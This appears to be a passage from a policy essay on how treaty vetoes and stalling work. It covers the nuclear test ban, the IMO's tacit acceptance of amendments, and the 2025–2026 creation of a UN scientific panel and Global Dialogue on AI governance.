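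A clause that requires named states to ratify a treaty before it takes effect gives each of them a veto. After India blocked a nuclear test ban at a consensus forum in Geneva in 1996, Australia took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. But the treaty can't take effect until 44 named states ratify it. Nearly thirty years later, nine ratifications were still missing, including those of the United States, China and Russia, which revoked its own in 2023. India is also one of the 44, so it can still keep the treaty from taking effect even though it couldn't stop the text from being adopted. Even so, North Korea was the only country known to have exploded a nuclear device in the quarter century after India and Pakistan's 1998 tests.

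Interim measures are aimed at states that stall because they profit from delay. In the earlier example, a government gained 2 units a month without an agreement and lost 0.1 by negotiating. If both sides freeze the disputed activity during the talks, the government only loses the 0.1, so it has a reason to finish. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped nuclear tests in this way in November 1958. The freeze lasted almost three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961 with a large series that it must have begun preparing during the freeze.

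A freeze can also reverse the roles, because a side that prefers it to any likely treaty will start to stall. In AI, a freeze would probably suit the leader, at least until its rival had built up enough computing power to break out of it. Both sides must consent to a freeze, and a government benefiting from delay has no reason to agree unless it fears something worse.

Drafters can reduce how often the parties have to consent. A government that wants no limits only has to stall if the limits lapse unless renewed, but it has to win a vote if they continue until the parties end them. The IMO applies a similar default to amendments, which take effect on a set date, at least 16 months after adoption, unless enough states object. Members have used this procedure for 50 years, according to BIMCO's *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025), written for shipowners.

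In October 2025, however, many members wanted the shipping emissions rules to need explicit acceptance, so that they would take effect only once enough governments had consented. BIMCO expected this to delay the rules well beyond 2027, if they took effect at all. The meeting adjourned before voting on this. Governments had accepted the default of tacit acceptance for decades while it covered mostly uncontroversial adjustments, but many resisted it when a great deal of money was at stake.

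An AI treaty could probably use such a rule for technical details, such as how large a training run must be to require approval. Those numbers will go out of date quickly, and a consensus rule would let one government block updates. The leading countries would still have to accept the rule, and they would probably insist on a right to leave.

### Talks without a text to block

Governments can also avoid a veto by not negotiating a text. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, both by consensus. The resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), confines both bodies to non-military matters. The panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. They write an annual report that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive".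 The Dialogue lasts up to two days and ends with a summary by its two co-chairs.

The resolution gives governments no power to approve the panel's report and no role in writing the co-chairs' first summary. By contrast, governments approve the summaries of the IPCC's climate reports line by line, which gives a reluctant state many more chances to delay the work.

The appointment of the panel's members was the one point at which a government might have stopped it. The secretary-general had recommended a list of 40 people after an open call. In February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote and called the panel and the Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The Assembly approved the whole list by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. The United States and Paraguay voted against it.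 Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, Ukraine because of the Russian nominee's links to a state-owned bank.

The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. It evidently saw little risk in attending a forum that could not commit it to anything.

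The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas of "emerging convergence" found by the co-chairs: AI holds promise but has wide effects on society; poorer countries need computing power, data and skills; governments must protect human rights, and children in particular; and no single government, company or institution can govern AI alone. Few governments, if any, would disagree with these. Safe and trustworthy AI was one of the meeting's four themes, but it is not among the areas of convergence. Governments may care less about it. Tanner and colleagues report that in the written consultations beforehand, governments ranked building capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first.

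The panel may matter more than the Dialogue. Whether a government waits or negotiates depends partly on how likely it thinks a catastrophe is, and a panel whose reports no government edits could change that estimate. Its co-chairs deliberately made no policy recommendations, to keep the evidence out of politics. According to its first report, the length of software tasks AI agents can handle is doubling every four to seven months, while reliable ways to control them lag behind. These findings can only influence leaders who are willing to believe them, and the American vote against the panel is a discouraging sign.

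The protection from blocking is also temporary. The next Dialogue meets in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, with co-chairs from South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Under the 2025 resolution, the co-chairs must hold consultations among governments to agree on "common understandings" about the priorities for governing AI. Reluctant governments will then be able to bracket wording they dispute. The Assembly may decide, in its session beginning in September 2027, whether the panel and the Dialogue continue. The United States would probably lose a vote on that, but it could still withhold experts, money and attention.
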